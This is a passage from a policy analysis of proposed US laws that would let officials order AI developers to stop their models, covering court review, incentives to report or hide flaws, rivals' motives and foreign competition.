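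The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly let a court hear a company's claim that the Secretary stopped its model to punish it for criticizing the government, because that claim is about how the Secretary used a valid power. A judge might hear it anyway, since courts usually want very explicit wording before they accept that Congress has barred constitutional claims. Congress should explicitly extend the exception to claims about how the power is used, because this is exactly the abuse that critics fear.

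Until an order is final, the developer's main protection is a hearing inside the department. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Secretary must justify the order at that hearing. The developer can also see the information the Secretary relied on. However, the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, who would then be unlikely to overturn the order if it was a political decision.

An order can stay in force while a judge considers it, as the bill already provides by default for final orders. California's proposal, as UA.News describes it, would likewise let an order take effect at once while the developer asked a court to suspend it. Keeping the order in force weakens the reasonable argument for keeping judges out at first, which is that a judge who knows little about AI might suspend an order overnight and let an attack spread, and that some of the evidence may be secret.

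A better rule for provisional orders would give a court 72 hours to decide only whether somebody ran the test, whether the order fits the result, and whether the Secretary treated all developers with the same flaw alike. The judge would not have to estimate the probability of a disaster. The review would not delay the order, but it would take some lawyers and engineers away from the incident for a day or two.

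### Would developers stop reporting?

Maldonado warns that companies may become less open about weaknesses if the government responds with recalls. The events after June do not clearly support this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins in July and August, weeks after Anthropic had lost its models. But Google told the public nothing until a newspaper asked, and nobody can count the cases that companies have kept secret.

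Developers still have an incentive to hide incidents. Suppose a full stop would cost developer A $100 million, and A expects a 30% chance of one if it reports a flaw. Reporting then has an expected cost of $30 million. If A hides the flaw and has a 10% chance of being caught and stopped later, the expected cost of that stop is $10 million. For reporting to cost less, the fine for hiding the flaw would have to exceed $200 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules would take 200 days to reach that sum, and the AI Kill Switch Act's $2 million a day would take 100.

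Better detection would work faster than larger fines. With a 50% chance of being caught, hiding the flaw would cost A $50 million on average even without a fine, so A would do better to report it. Victims, outside testers and employees can all raise that chance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is slightly too strong, because the U.S. House of Representatives text would let any member of the public report a safety incident in confidence. But Commerce would not have to read the report, and employees would need protection from dismissal to risk making one.

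The law could also encourage early reporting by promising that officials will normally begin with a narrow restriction when a developer reports a flaw early. If the narrow restriction costs A $10 million instead of $100 million, reporting has an expected cost of $3 million, well below the $10 million for hiding the flaw. A would then have a reason to report even without fines. Immunity from emergency orders would be a mistake, since a dangerous model could then keep running because its developer had reported it.

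Developers that report promptly should also avoid fines for honest mistakes, and officials should keep their technical details confidential. Similarly, US pilots who report an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act offers less protection, because it requires Homeland Security to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine, but not when it decides how severe an order should be. Any protection should end if a developer left out important facts, because otherwise it could report a minor symptom to get mild treatment for a serious flaw.

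### Who gains when a rival has to stop?

If officials order developer A to shut down its model for 45 days, some of its customers will move to its competitor B and stay there. If A earns $20 billion a year, it would lose about $2.5 billion during the shutdown. Permanently losing 10% of its business would reduce its earnings by another $2 billion a year, which would exceed the shutdown loss within 15 months. B therefore has a motive to report A's flaws and exaggerate them. Officials should accept B's reports, since competitors often have the skill to find flaws, but officials should repeat the tests themselves and run them on B's model too.

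Foreign competitors pose a harder problem. Thierer argues that American law does not govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. He compares AI to commercial drones, where the United States imposed years of approvals and paperwork while China came to dominate the market. The comparison fits licensing better than an emergency power, which would affect few companies, usually briefly. But a broad or unpredictable power could still drive buyers away, and CyberScoop's article questions whether any foreign government would want American AI agents that the US government can switch off.

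Supporters expect the opposite. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said in the announcement from Lieu's office that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers with reliable controls will win customers. Neither side has offered much evidence about what buyers do. Both predictions may be right, but about different powers. A British hospital may well prefer a model that its developer can stop in an emergency, but avoid one that a foreign government can withdraw without giving a reason.

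During an incident, customers may also move to a foreign model that has the same flaw. Developer C's model is still available after A and B stop, but it follows the same hidden text. The designated body could reduce this risk by publishing a list of models that recently passed its test, which any developer, American or foreign, could apply to take. Companies on the list would gain business, so the body would have to test applicants quickly and in the order they applied.
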